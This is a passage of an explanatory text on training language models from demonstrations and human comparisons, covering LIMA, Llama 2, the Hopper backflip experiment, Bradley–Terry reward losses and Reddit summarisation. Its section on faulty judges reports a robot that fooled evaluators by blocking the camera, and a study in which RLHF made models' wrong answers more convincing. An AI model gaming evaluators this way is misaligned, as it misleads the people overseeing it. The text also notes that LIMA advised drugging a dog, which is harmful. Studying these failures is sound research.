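The Stack Exchange answers needed a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. The researchers automatically discarded answers written in the first person, because an assistant shouldn't sound like a forum member recalling their own experience. For their own 200 answers, which they describe as laborious to write, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

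LIMA relied heavily on judgements to choose its targets, although it is usually cited as an argument for demonstrations. The researchers wrote only a fifth of the targets. Users of Stack Exchange and Reddit wrote more than half, and other users' votes helped select those answers. An answer that beats dozens of others, or gets ten more upvotes than downvotes, is a better target than the winner of a single comparison because it is more likely to be good in its own right.

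The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on these pairs with the standard loss and no reinforcement learning. The pairs totaled about 750,000 tokens. During training, the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while the model's answers, as rated by ChatGPT, got better. The researchers therefore couldn't use the loss to decide when to stop, and instead compared saved versions of the model by hand on 50 held-out prompts.

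They then collected one answer from LIMA and one from each of five other models to 300 test prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with each of the others and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also generally did better than a version of Alpaca with the same base model and 52,000 training examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half as excellent and six as failures.

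Very small additions to the training data sometimes had large effects. LIMA had no conversations among its 1,000 pairs, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers retrained it with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with prescribed structures, such as a product page with named sections, greatly improved its answers to other prompts that specified a structure. For example, it could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, though the data contained no marketing plans. The comparison with and without the 30 conversations used only ten test conversations, but it is probably the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis, because the base model and nearly all the data stayed the same.

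### Quality, diversity and quantity

To find out why so few pairs worked, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different collections. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

The model scored half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange pairs than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered pairs also beat 2,000 wikiHow pairs, which have good answers but only "how to" prompts. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange pairs made no clear difference.

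Some of the half-point gain from filtering for quality may be a reward for length, because the filters removed every answer under 1,200 characters and ChatGPT's grading instructions reserved the top three grades for detailed answers. Length can't explain everything, since the wikiHow answers were more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones and the model trained on wikiHow did worse. However, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the two sites differ in more than the variety of their prompts.

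The result on quantity is about adding more pairs from the same source. It fits with FLAN, where adding new task clusters kept helping but adding new templates didn't. A developer who already has 2,000 good forum answers would probably gain little from another 30,000, but might gain a lot from 30 conversations.

### What LIMA's evaluation could not show

LIMA's success against DaVinci003 doesn't show that a thousand targets can replace RLHF. The two models had different pretraining, and LLaMA may have been a better starting point. To find out, someone would have to apply RLHF to LLaMA and compare the result with LIMA. Of the models compared with LIMA in the study, only Alpaca had the same base model, but its targets differed from LIMA's in source as well as number, because another model had generated them.

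The test prompts were also similar to the training prompts. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but the paper says that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that this shows in the data. Of the 50 answers that the researchers graded, 43 were to prompts with a training example in a related format. The researchers added 13 prompts to the 7 without one, and LIMA failed on 4 of these 20. That is encouraging, but 20 prompts is a small sample, so the true failure rate could be quite different.

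More importantly, crowd workers said which answer they preferred, and nobody systematically checked whether the answers were true. As with the question about garlic and colds, a reader who doesn't know the subject can reward the better-written answer. The design favours a model that has learned style, so it can't show whether style was all that was missing. Judging a single answer per prompt also hides unreliability, and the researchers warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often leads to a weak response. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely. When a user proposed slipping something into the food of a neighbour's dog, it recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it.

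*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured correctness instead, training Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on increasing numbers of examples and testing them on tasks with right answers. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling brought a similar proportional gain. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, a handful of examples gave the models the right style, but their scores kept rising with more. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". These continued gains are compatible with LIMA's plateau if ChatGPT's helpfulness grades mostly reflect style, because a model can keep improving at mathematics long after its style stops improving.

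*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compares individual tokens and reaches a similar view. It agrees that much of the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but reports that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Some supporters of the hypothesis point to the small number of examples required, and others to the small number of parameters that need to change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a common measure, the length of the program needed to get a given performance out of a model. The pretrained versions of two open models could perform strongly, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved the same performance.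 The abilities become accessible in pretraining, as the hypothesis says, but a gigabyte seems like a lot of information to call a format. By comparison, LIMA's 750,000 tokens come to about three megabytes of text.

### Why Llama 2's developers stopped buying targets

Llama 2-Chat is the dialogue version of Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, began its fine-tuning with public instruction data, but found that much of the third-party data lacked the variety and quality needed for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples and had labelers write new ones, with the same labeler writing both the prompt and the answer. One labeler asked for a poem to help remember the first ten elements, with a line for each, and then had to write it.

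The labelers had passed four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and the last required them to write responses to at least six prompts. Reviewers read the labelers' answers, corrected small faults, and rejected any answer that needed major changes.

The Llama 2 team stopped at 27,540 pairs after finding that tens of thousands were enough for a good result. They also compared 180 human answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised that the model's answers were often competitive. They decided to put more effort into comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091, more than 50 for each written target.

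SFT trains a model to copy its targets, so if it succeeds, the model should write answers about as good as the labelers'. Once it does, more targets from the same labelers will mostly teach it what it can already do.

Touvron and colleagues write that many of them at first preferred written targets because of their denser signal. They changed their minds, and their explanation, which combines findings with opinions, is one of the best-known arguments for comparing answers.

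| Remark | Basis |
|---|---|
| A few thousand good targets worked better than millions of third-party ones | Observed, but with no scores |
| Targets from different vendors produced markedly different models | Observed, but with no scores |
| The model's answers were often as good as the labelers' | A check of 180 examples by hand, with no score |
| Even skilled labelers write very unevenly, and the model learns their worst work too | Impression, though the second half follows from the loss |
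| Labelers are more consistent when they compare | Argument; the paper itself says "arguably" |
| The best labelers' writing sets a ceiling for SFT | Argument |
| Comparisons save money and time | Asserted, with no costs or hours |
| A reward model predicts clear preferences much better than slight ones | Measured |

The paper illustrates the point about uneven writing with a plot in which the worst answers disappear over successive versions of the model. The plot shows that training with comparisons improved the model's answers, but it doesn't show how much labelers vary when they compare answers, or whether they vary less than when they write them.

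People are fairly consistent when judging clear differences between responses, but not very consistent about small ones. Llama 2's labelers also rated how much better their chosen response was. The helpfulness reward model picked the same response 80.7% of the time when they had rated it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure, where chance would give 50%. Touvron and colleagues attribute this drop partly to subjectivity, and say that labelers also agreed with each other less about similar responses. In LIMA's evaluation, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, counting half a point whenever only one of them called a tie.

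The labelers' consistency may also be partly due to how Meta chose them. In one test, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and only those who agreed with the team on more than 26 passed. They also had to pass writing tests, so the selection process doesn't show whether people are naturally more consistent at writing answers or at comparing them. An experiment could settle this by having several people write answers to the same prompts, several others compare the same pairs of answers, and independent judges rate the results of both on one scale.

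Labelers' skill also limits the model less strictly than the remark suggests. A model that always picks its most probable answer can avoid mistakes that only a minority of labelers make, as in the Canberra example. It can also combine a labeler's style with knowledge from pretraining that the labeler lacks. Still, SFT does not train it to write better condolence notes than the ones in the data. Touvron and colleagues argue that labelers can judge writing that is better than their own, just as people can appreciate art without being artists.

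The preferred response in a comparison isn't always a suitable target. In 35% of the pairs in their safety data, both responses were unsafe. The labeler still chose the better one, which was useful for training the reward model, but a developer who fine-tuned on all the winners would have trained the model to give unsafe answers in those cases.

### Does "few but good" hold up?

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, tested these ideas with 1,070 fine-tuned models. They trained 12 pretrained models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on ten datasets under uniform conditions, and reported results mainly for ten of the 12. Most runs used 1,000 examples from a single dataset. They evaluated the models on mathematics, programming, knowledge, exams and following instructions.

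Training on a small number of examples worked well. The researchers also trained three of the models on 20,000 examples and found no consistent gain in accuracy over training on 1,000. They suggest that the larger sets sometimes moved the model away from its best state.

The evidence for "good" was weaker, at least if it means careful selection by people. LIMA's data gave no substantial advantage over equally large random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, which were less carefully curated. FLAN's data made the models worse at most tasks, except for one set of factual questions much like its own. In FLAN's original experiments, tuning also harmed small models, but size can't be the whole reason here, because other datasets improved the same models. The very short answers in FLAN's data are an obvious possible cause, but the study doesn't isolate their effect.

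The datasets that helped most were those whose targets the pretrained model already assigned high probability. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token. Low perplexity predicted larger gains more reliably than the length of the examples or their similarity to the test. This fits the mathematics results of Li, Qiu and colleagues, where the targets also seem to have drawn out existing abilities more than they added new ones. However, the perplexity result is a correlation over ten datasets, and the models were much smaller than LIMA.

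Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage from 20,000 examples across many combinations of dataset and test. A gain confined to mathematics would not count as consistent, so their result does not necessarily contradict the power law in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*.

Two studies from 2026 tried to define a good example more precisely. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) favours examples that, when included in the model's prompt, make other, difficult instructions easier for it. Models trained on a tenth of the data, selected this way, did better than models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation, and so did models trained on a tenth selected by rival methods. These results are good evidence that the full collection contained a lot of redundant or harmful material, but weaker evidence for any one definition of quality, especially as random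 samples did so well in Harada and colleagues' experiments.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples by one simple measure at a time, divided them into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, and trained a model on each group. The most reliable predictor of a useful example was its response ratio, which is higher when the answer makes up more of the example. This may be partly because the loss usually ignores the prompt, so a group with long answers and short prompts gives the model more tokens to learn from out of the same total.

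The evidence therefore supports using small collections to teach a model to answer in the expected way, and removing bad examples from them. It doesn't clearly show that a thousand answers chosen by hand work better than a thousand from a decent automatic source. Nor does it support small collections for difficult skills, and developers haven't relied on them for that. The SFT stages of IQuest-Q1, the 2026 model that works through a command line, used almost 400,000 times as many tokens as LIMA.

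### Needing few targets and needing none

Comparing answers may still be easier than writing them if a thousand targets are enough, but the time saved matters less than it would for a million. A developer can hire good writers, give them half an hour for each of the thousand answers, and pay for 500 hours of work.

The loss still requires a target for each of those thousand prompts. LIMA could write a marketing plan without having one in its data because people had written six other structured answers for it to train on. Llama 2-Chat's later training also required a target for each prompt. The model produced several answers, the reward model scored them, and the developers fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. No labeler wrote that target, but the model could produce it only after training on targets that labelers had written.

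Needing only a small number of targets helps when good answers are expensive to collect. A few hundred people could probably write a thousand decent condolence notes between them. It doesn't help with a task where people can recognise a good answer but can't write one, because the developer can't get even one target from a labeler.

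## A simulated backflip: behaviour people can judge but not demonstrate

Hopper is a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, which it moves by applying torque (twisting force) at its joints. Anyone can see whether it has landed a backflip, but to demonstrate one for a model to copy, a person would have to supply the torques many times a second. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper to do backflips without demonstrations. Instead, they repeatedly showed a person two short clips of its movements and asked which was better.

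They argue that imitation doesn't suit robots with many moving parts and bodies very unlike a human one. This is plausible, but they didn't have anyone try to steer Hopper by hand, and the argument applies only to demonstrating the torques. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), researchers taught a simulated robot to backflip from one video and 350 human annotations. The video shows how the flip should look but not which torques produce it, so it can't be a training target the way a written answer can.

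### Nine hundred choices between short clips

At first Hopper moves at random and presumably falls over. The software cuts clips of about a second and a half from its movements and shows an evaluator two at a time. The evaluator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. A neural network learns from these choices to give a score, or reward, to each moment of movement. Reinforcement learning then changes Hopper's behaviour to earn more reward, and the software cuts new clips from the new behaviour.

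The backflip took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, or under four seconds each. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. At two clips per comparison, the evaluator saw at most 45 minutes of this, or about 1%. Writing a reward function by hand took the researchers two hours, a little over an hour longer than the comparisons, and produced a much less elegant backflip.

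The researchers, who knew exactly what they wanted, judged the backflip themselves. Contractors did most of the judging on a set of standard tasks. These tasks already had a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the learning software and used only to measure the results.

| Task | Comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | The researchers |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, moving forward on one leg | 800 | The researchers |
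| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | The researchers |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors for six, a researcher for two |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |

The figures for human time are slightly inconsistent. For the standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues give 15 minutes to five hours in their introduction and 30 minutes to five hours in their results. They report that contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that speed, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so the five-hour figure is right only for contractors near the faster end of that range.

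With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. It generally needed one to two times as many comparisons from people as from an artificial judge that always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward. On one task, human judgements worked better than the artificial judge's, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The Atari results were more mixed. In Enduro, human judgements beat the programmed reward because contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks, software trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

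The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers collected all of an artificial judge's comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The early clips didn't show this behaviour, so the judge had no chance to reject it.

Later researchers have taught Hopper a double backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 comparisons and a reward network that considers a whole sequence of movements, because counting rotations requires memory. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) collected 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes by comparing groups of clips, so that one decision produced preferences for many pairs.

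### Turning choices into scores

To learn from choices, the reward network needs a rule that connects them to scores. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 and which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If A has the score r_A and B has the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

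where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The score of a clip is the sum of the rewards for each moment in it. For text, a reward model usually gives the whole response one score.

Suppose a reward model gives the two condolence notes from earlier scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of choices will favour A. Training again uses maximum likelihood, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the choice that the labeler made:

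loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 nats. The table shows how one gradient step with a step size of 1 changes the scores.

| Labeler's choice | Loss | New score of A | New score of B | New probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 1.51 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| B | 1.17 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.36 |

This loss needs a label for every pair, as the SFT loss needs a target for every prompt.

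Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss, so a high score shows only that people will probably prefer the response to lower-scoring ones, not that the response is good.

People also sometimes press the wrong key when comparing clips. Under the plain formula, choosing a clip that scores 10 points lower than its rival adds 10 nats to the loss, enough to outweigh many correct choices. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability of choosing A over B to 0.9σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05. A single mistake then adds at most 3 nats.

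### Comparing against scoring

The usual case for comparisons combines three arguments. Recognising a good result takes less skill than producing one. The judge can react to two real answers instead of having to imagine the ideal one. Labelers also don't need a common scale, since one may give a note seven out of ten and another may give it five, but both can say which of two notes is warmer.

The argument about scales is a reason not to ask for scores, but it doesn't apply to written answers, since writers don't use a scale either. Much of the evidence that comparing is easy is about comparing versus scoring, so it doesn't show that comparing is easier than writing.

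The theory goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled a comparison as picking the stronger of two noisy impressions. With his model, one can recover a scale from a set of choices, but the model takes those choices as given, so it is not evidence that they are easy to make.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers for each task. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. To compare the two methods, the researchers converted the numbers into choices by checking which item in a pair had received the higher number.

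| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
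| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, although a 40% error rate on spelling is not much better than chance. The taglines and search results have no right answers, so their errors are disagreements between workers. The times are for a whole task. If workers saw each item in only one pair, they would have given half as many answers, which may account for much of the time saved.

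The accuracy result is still striking because a pair of scores already contains a comparison, so the scores should be at least as informative. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring both and checking which number is higher. They also show that comparing isn't always better, because a score carries more information. Which method gives better estimates depends on how much noisier the scores are, and they advise testing both on a few items with known answers.

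Translation is a counterexample. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), 14 people compared pairs of machine translations and 16 rated translations from one to five. Agreement was about equally low for both, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that removing inconsistent raters from the ratings and disputed translations from the comparisons raised agreement to 0.51 for ratings but only 0.39 for comparisons.

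### Comparing against writing

None of those people wrote an answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They write that relative judgements are "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations." They make this remark while reviewing earlier work and give no measurement to support it. The papers they cite alongside it trained models on preferences, and their own experiments compare training methods, so neither tests whether comparisons are easier to collect.

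Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, say more cautiously that comparisons "may be easier to obtain". For mathematics problems, they give costs of $0.0023 for a target and $0.0011 for a comparison, but GPT-4o produced both, so these prices don't measure how easy people find either task.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed the same trained labelers writing summaries of passages from books, mostly novels, and choosing between summaries that a model had written. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes. Writing a summary then took 4 minutes, for a total of 6.5, and choosing took 1.5, for a total of 4.

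Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which gave three pairs for one reading. The average time per comparison fell to 1.8 minutes, less than a third of the time it took to write a summary. Writers could also have produced several summaries after one reading, but when the researchers asked them for summaries of different lengths, the results were too similar to be worth the extra writing.

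Wu and colleagues also compared the resulting models, which all had 6 billion parameters. The hours in the table are calculated from 6.5 minutes per written summary and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

| Training data | Labelers' time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | About 1,080 hours | Similar to the row below |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About 690 hours | Similar to the row above |
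| 20,000 written summaries | About 2,170 hours | Clearly worse than the row below |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | About 1,380 hours | The best of the four |

This is good evidence for comparisons because it covers both what labelers can supply and what the model learns. But it comes from only one task and one model size, and both mixtures included thousands of written summaries.

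How much time a comparison saves depends on how long the labeler has to read. Labelers took over 12 hours to read a whole book and a little over an hour to summarise it. A labeler who read the book only to choose between two summaries would save at most about one hour in thirteen.

Reading also takes up most of the time when the answers are long. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took just under a minute on average per judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took 419 seconds, longer than Wu and colleagues' labelers took to read and summarize a passage.

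Results from studies with robots are similarly mixed. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who compared a robot's movements rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard questionnaire. A separate group, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm, had rated it at 31.7. The researchers found no evidence that comparing was more mentally tiring, but this does not show that it was less tiring, and each group had only 12 people. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants made about 41 comparisons in half an hour and became severely fatigued. Describing what they wanted in their own words was less of a burden.

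In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), users found a robot hard to steer by remote control, but they didn't rate a system that combined demonstrations with comparisons as easier than one that used demonstrations alone. Some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each new pair, which is a fault of the software, but one user found it tricky to tell what they were being asked in the comparison.

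### At most one bit

OpenAI describes the backflip as the product of about 900 bits of feedback. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and less when the answer is predictable. If a reward model gives option A a 69% chance of being preferred, the labeler's choice carries 0.89 bits on average, compared with 0.08 at 99%. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained several reward networks and asked evaluators about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Evaluators could also call a tie, so the 900-bit figure is approximate, not a strict limit.

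Nine hundred bits is about 113 bytes, or a line or two of plain text. That is too little to specify the torques for even one flip in any detail. Hopper learned the torques by trial and error in the simulator, and the comparisons only guided the search.

A written target carries far more information than a comparison. For a given model, the amount is the SFT loss converted from nats to bits, so "It is Canberra", with a loss of 3.32 nats, carries 4.8 bits. Wu and colleagues estimate that a written summary could carry thousands of bits. But many of those bits describe incidental wording, such as "large" rather than "big", while the single bit from a comparison records which response the labeler thinks is better.

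That opinion can be wrong, so it carries less than one bit about the right answer. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of pairs for general helpfulness and 60% for summaries. If each pair has a right answer and both judges miss it equally often and independently, they must be right about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 72% for summaries. Each choice then carries only about 0.5 bits for helpfulness and 0.15 for summaries.

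More bits per example seem to matter most when there are few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of targets and comparisons, assuming that both cost the same. Below about 1,000 examples, targets alone worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of comparisons worked better. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% targets did as well as 20,000 with 75% targets. On school mathematics, though, comparisons alone worked badly. Spending even a tenth of the budget on targets raised scores by 15 to 20%, mainly by teaching the model to write out its steps in the expected format.

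### When the judge is wrong

In one example from OpenAI's announcement, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera. This only made it look as if the robot was grasping the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

Judges can also reward the wrong thing when their instructions leave out part of what the researchers want. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. The researchers had wanted something more like a real summary, but they had asked labelers only to make sure the summaries were accurate, and copied sentences usually are.

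*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a more worrying result. People judged whether a model's answers to questions were correct, and before RLHF they were wrong 42.9% of the time. After RLHF with a reward model trained for the task, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model got no better at the task, but its wrong answers became more convincing. With a general-purpose reward model, the error rate rose less, from 40.8% to 48.2%. People judged single answers rather than comparing pairs, so the figures don't apply directly to comparisons, though a convincing wrong answer would probably be preferred there too.

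Writing answers has the same problem, since a labeler who can't tell which of two answers about garlic fits the medical evidence probably can't write a correct one either. But mistakes in writing and in comparing have different effects. SFT copies a wrong target about as often as it appears in the data. RLHF optimizes for whatever the reward model scores highly, so if labelers have a consistent weakness, training will tend to find it and exploit it in every answer. The same study found that models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the cause is faulty scores rather than reinforcement learning as such.

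Another reply is to get more information from each judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators also marked the parts of each answer that they liked and disliked. This took only 9% longer than just choosing an answer, since they had to read both carefully anyway, and the researchers could build about ten training pairs from the marks instead of one.

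Developers can also use a model as the judge. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each comparison then costs one or two cents, including the cost of the text, compared with $1.30 for a human comparison. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on the model's comparisons did at least as well as models trained on human ones. But another language model graded the results, and it may share some biases with the model that chose the training data.

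Wu and colleagues made it feasible to judge summaries of whole books by breaking the task into smaller parts. Their software splits a book into passages, summarises each one, and then summarises the summaries until only one is left. A labeler judges each summary against the text it directly covers, without having to read the whole book, but can miss anything that depends on a wider context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The model was given only that passage and wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage, but the wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance.

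## Reddit summaries: demonstrations and comparisons on one task

The year before their work on books, several of the same OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these summaries as SFT targets and paid labelers to compare summaries of posts from the same collection. The model trained on both kinds of data wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the Reddit users' own.

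This was an early direct test of comparisons against demonstrations, but the conditions were unequal. Unpaid Reddit users had written the demonstrations for their own purposes, while trained labelers made the comparisons following the researchers' instructions.

### Free targets, paid comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million posts. They removed duplicates, overlong posts, posts on subjects such as suicide, and posts from forums that a general reader wouldn't understand, which left 287,790 posts. For SFT they needed a usable summary, so they kept only posts whose TL;DR was between 24 and 48 tokens long and not too profane. That left 123,169, of which they held out about 5%. Roughly two thirds of the posts are about relationships.

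The supervised baselines are GPT-3-style models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these pairs with the standard loss. At test time, they always output the most probable next token, which gave the best results.

Labelers then compared pairs of summaries written by the Reddit users, the supervised models, and successive versions of the models trained on feedback. The researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. They collected 64,832 comparisons and trained a reward model on them with the same kind of loss as in the backflip experiment. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model with one extra output for the score, and the researchers shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged zero.

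Reinforcement learning used the larger set of 287,790 posts, except those held out. More than half of these posts had no summary that the researchers considered suitable as a target, so SFT could not have used them.

### A reward with a penalty for drifting

A model trained only to get high scores may find summaries very unlike any that the labelers compared, for which the reward model's scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

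R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y is a summary, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The penalty grows as training makes a summary more probable than it was under the supervised model. The average of the logarithm over summaries written by π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_SFT), so researchers call this a KL penalty. It also encourages variety, because a model that always writes the same summary gives that summary a very high probability, which makes the penalty large.

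β sets the strength of the penalty, and the main experiments used 0.05. If training makes a summary a thousand times more probable, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or 0.35. Under the rule that connects scores to choices, a summary with a lead of 0.35 wins 59% of comparisons, so a fairly small improvement in quality can offset the penalty for a large change in probability.

The best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

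π\*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute for r in the average reward, which then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. Maximising the reward therefore means minimising a reverse divergence, whereas SFT minimises a forward divergence, which is averaged over target responses and so can't be estimated without them.

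The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. Of the two condolence notes, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. Suppose the supervised model writes A 1% of the time and B the other 99%.

| β | Factor by which the odds of A over B rise | How often the ideal model writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,981 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 8.9 million | 99.999% |

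With a strong penalty the model barely changes, and with a weak one it nearly always writes the highest-scoring answer. But if the supervised model gives an answer zero probability, the ideal model does too, however high that answer scores. This is another reason the feedback stage depends on the earlier demonstrations.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model ended up 14 nats from its supervised starting point. Over a 48-token summary, that is about 0.3 nats per token, so the tokens it generated were typically about a third more probable than under the supervised model.

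### Better than the Reddit users' own summaries

Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model 61% of the time, but those from a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 70%.

In one of the paper's examples, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle ride to the beach with a girl. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach and his question about what to bring, but leaves out that he has never been on a date. The feedback model's summary includes the first date, the bicycles and his nerves. This fits the labelers' ratings, in which the feedback models improved most on coverage of important information.

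The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and how the two lengths compare. They then used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After this correction, the larger feedback model still beat the Reddit users' summaries about 65% of the time.

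Labelers also rated summaries from one to seven. They gave the top mark to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the Reddit users'. The supervised model was trained to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, and its own were almost as good. A perfect imitator would win half of its comparisons with the Reddit users and get top marks 23% of the time. The supervised model's scores were therefore low mostly because the summaries it was trained on were rated low, and only slightly because it failed to match them.

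### News articles

The team also tried the Reddit models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. The news summaries differed so much in length that the team used ratings from one to seven instead of direct comparisons.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
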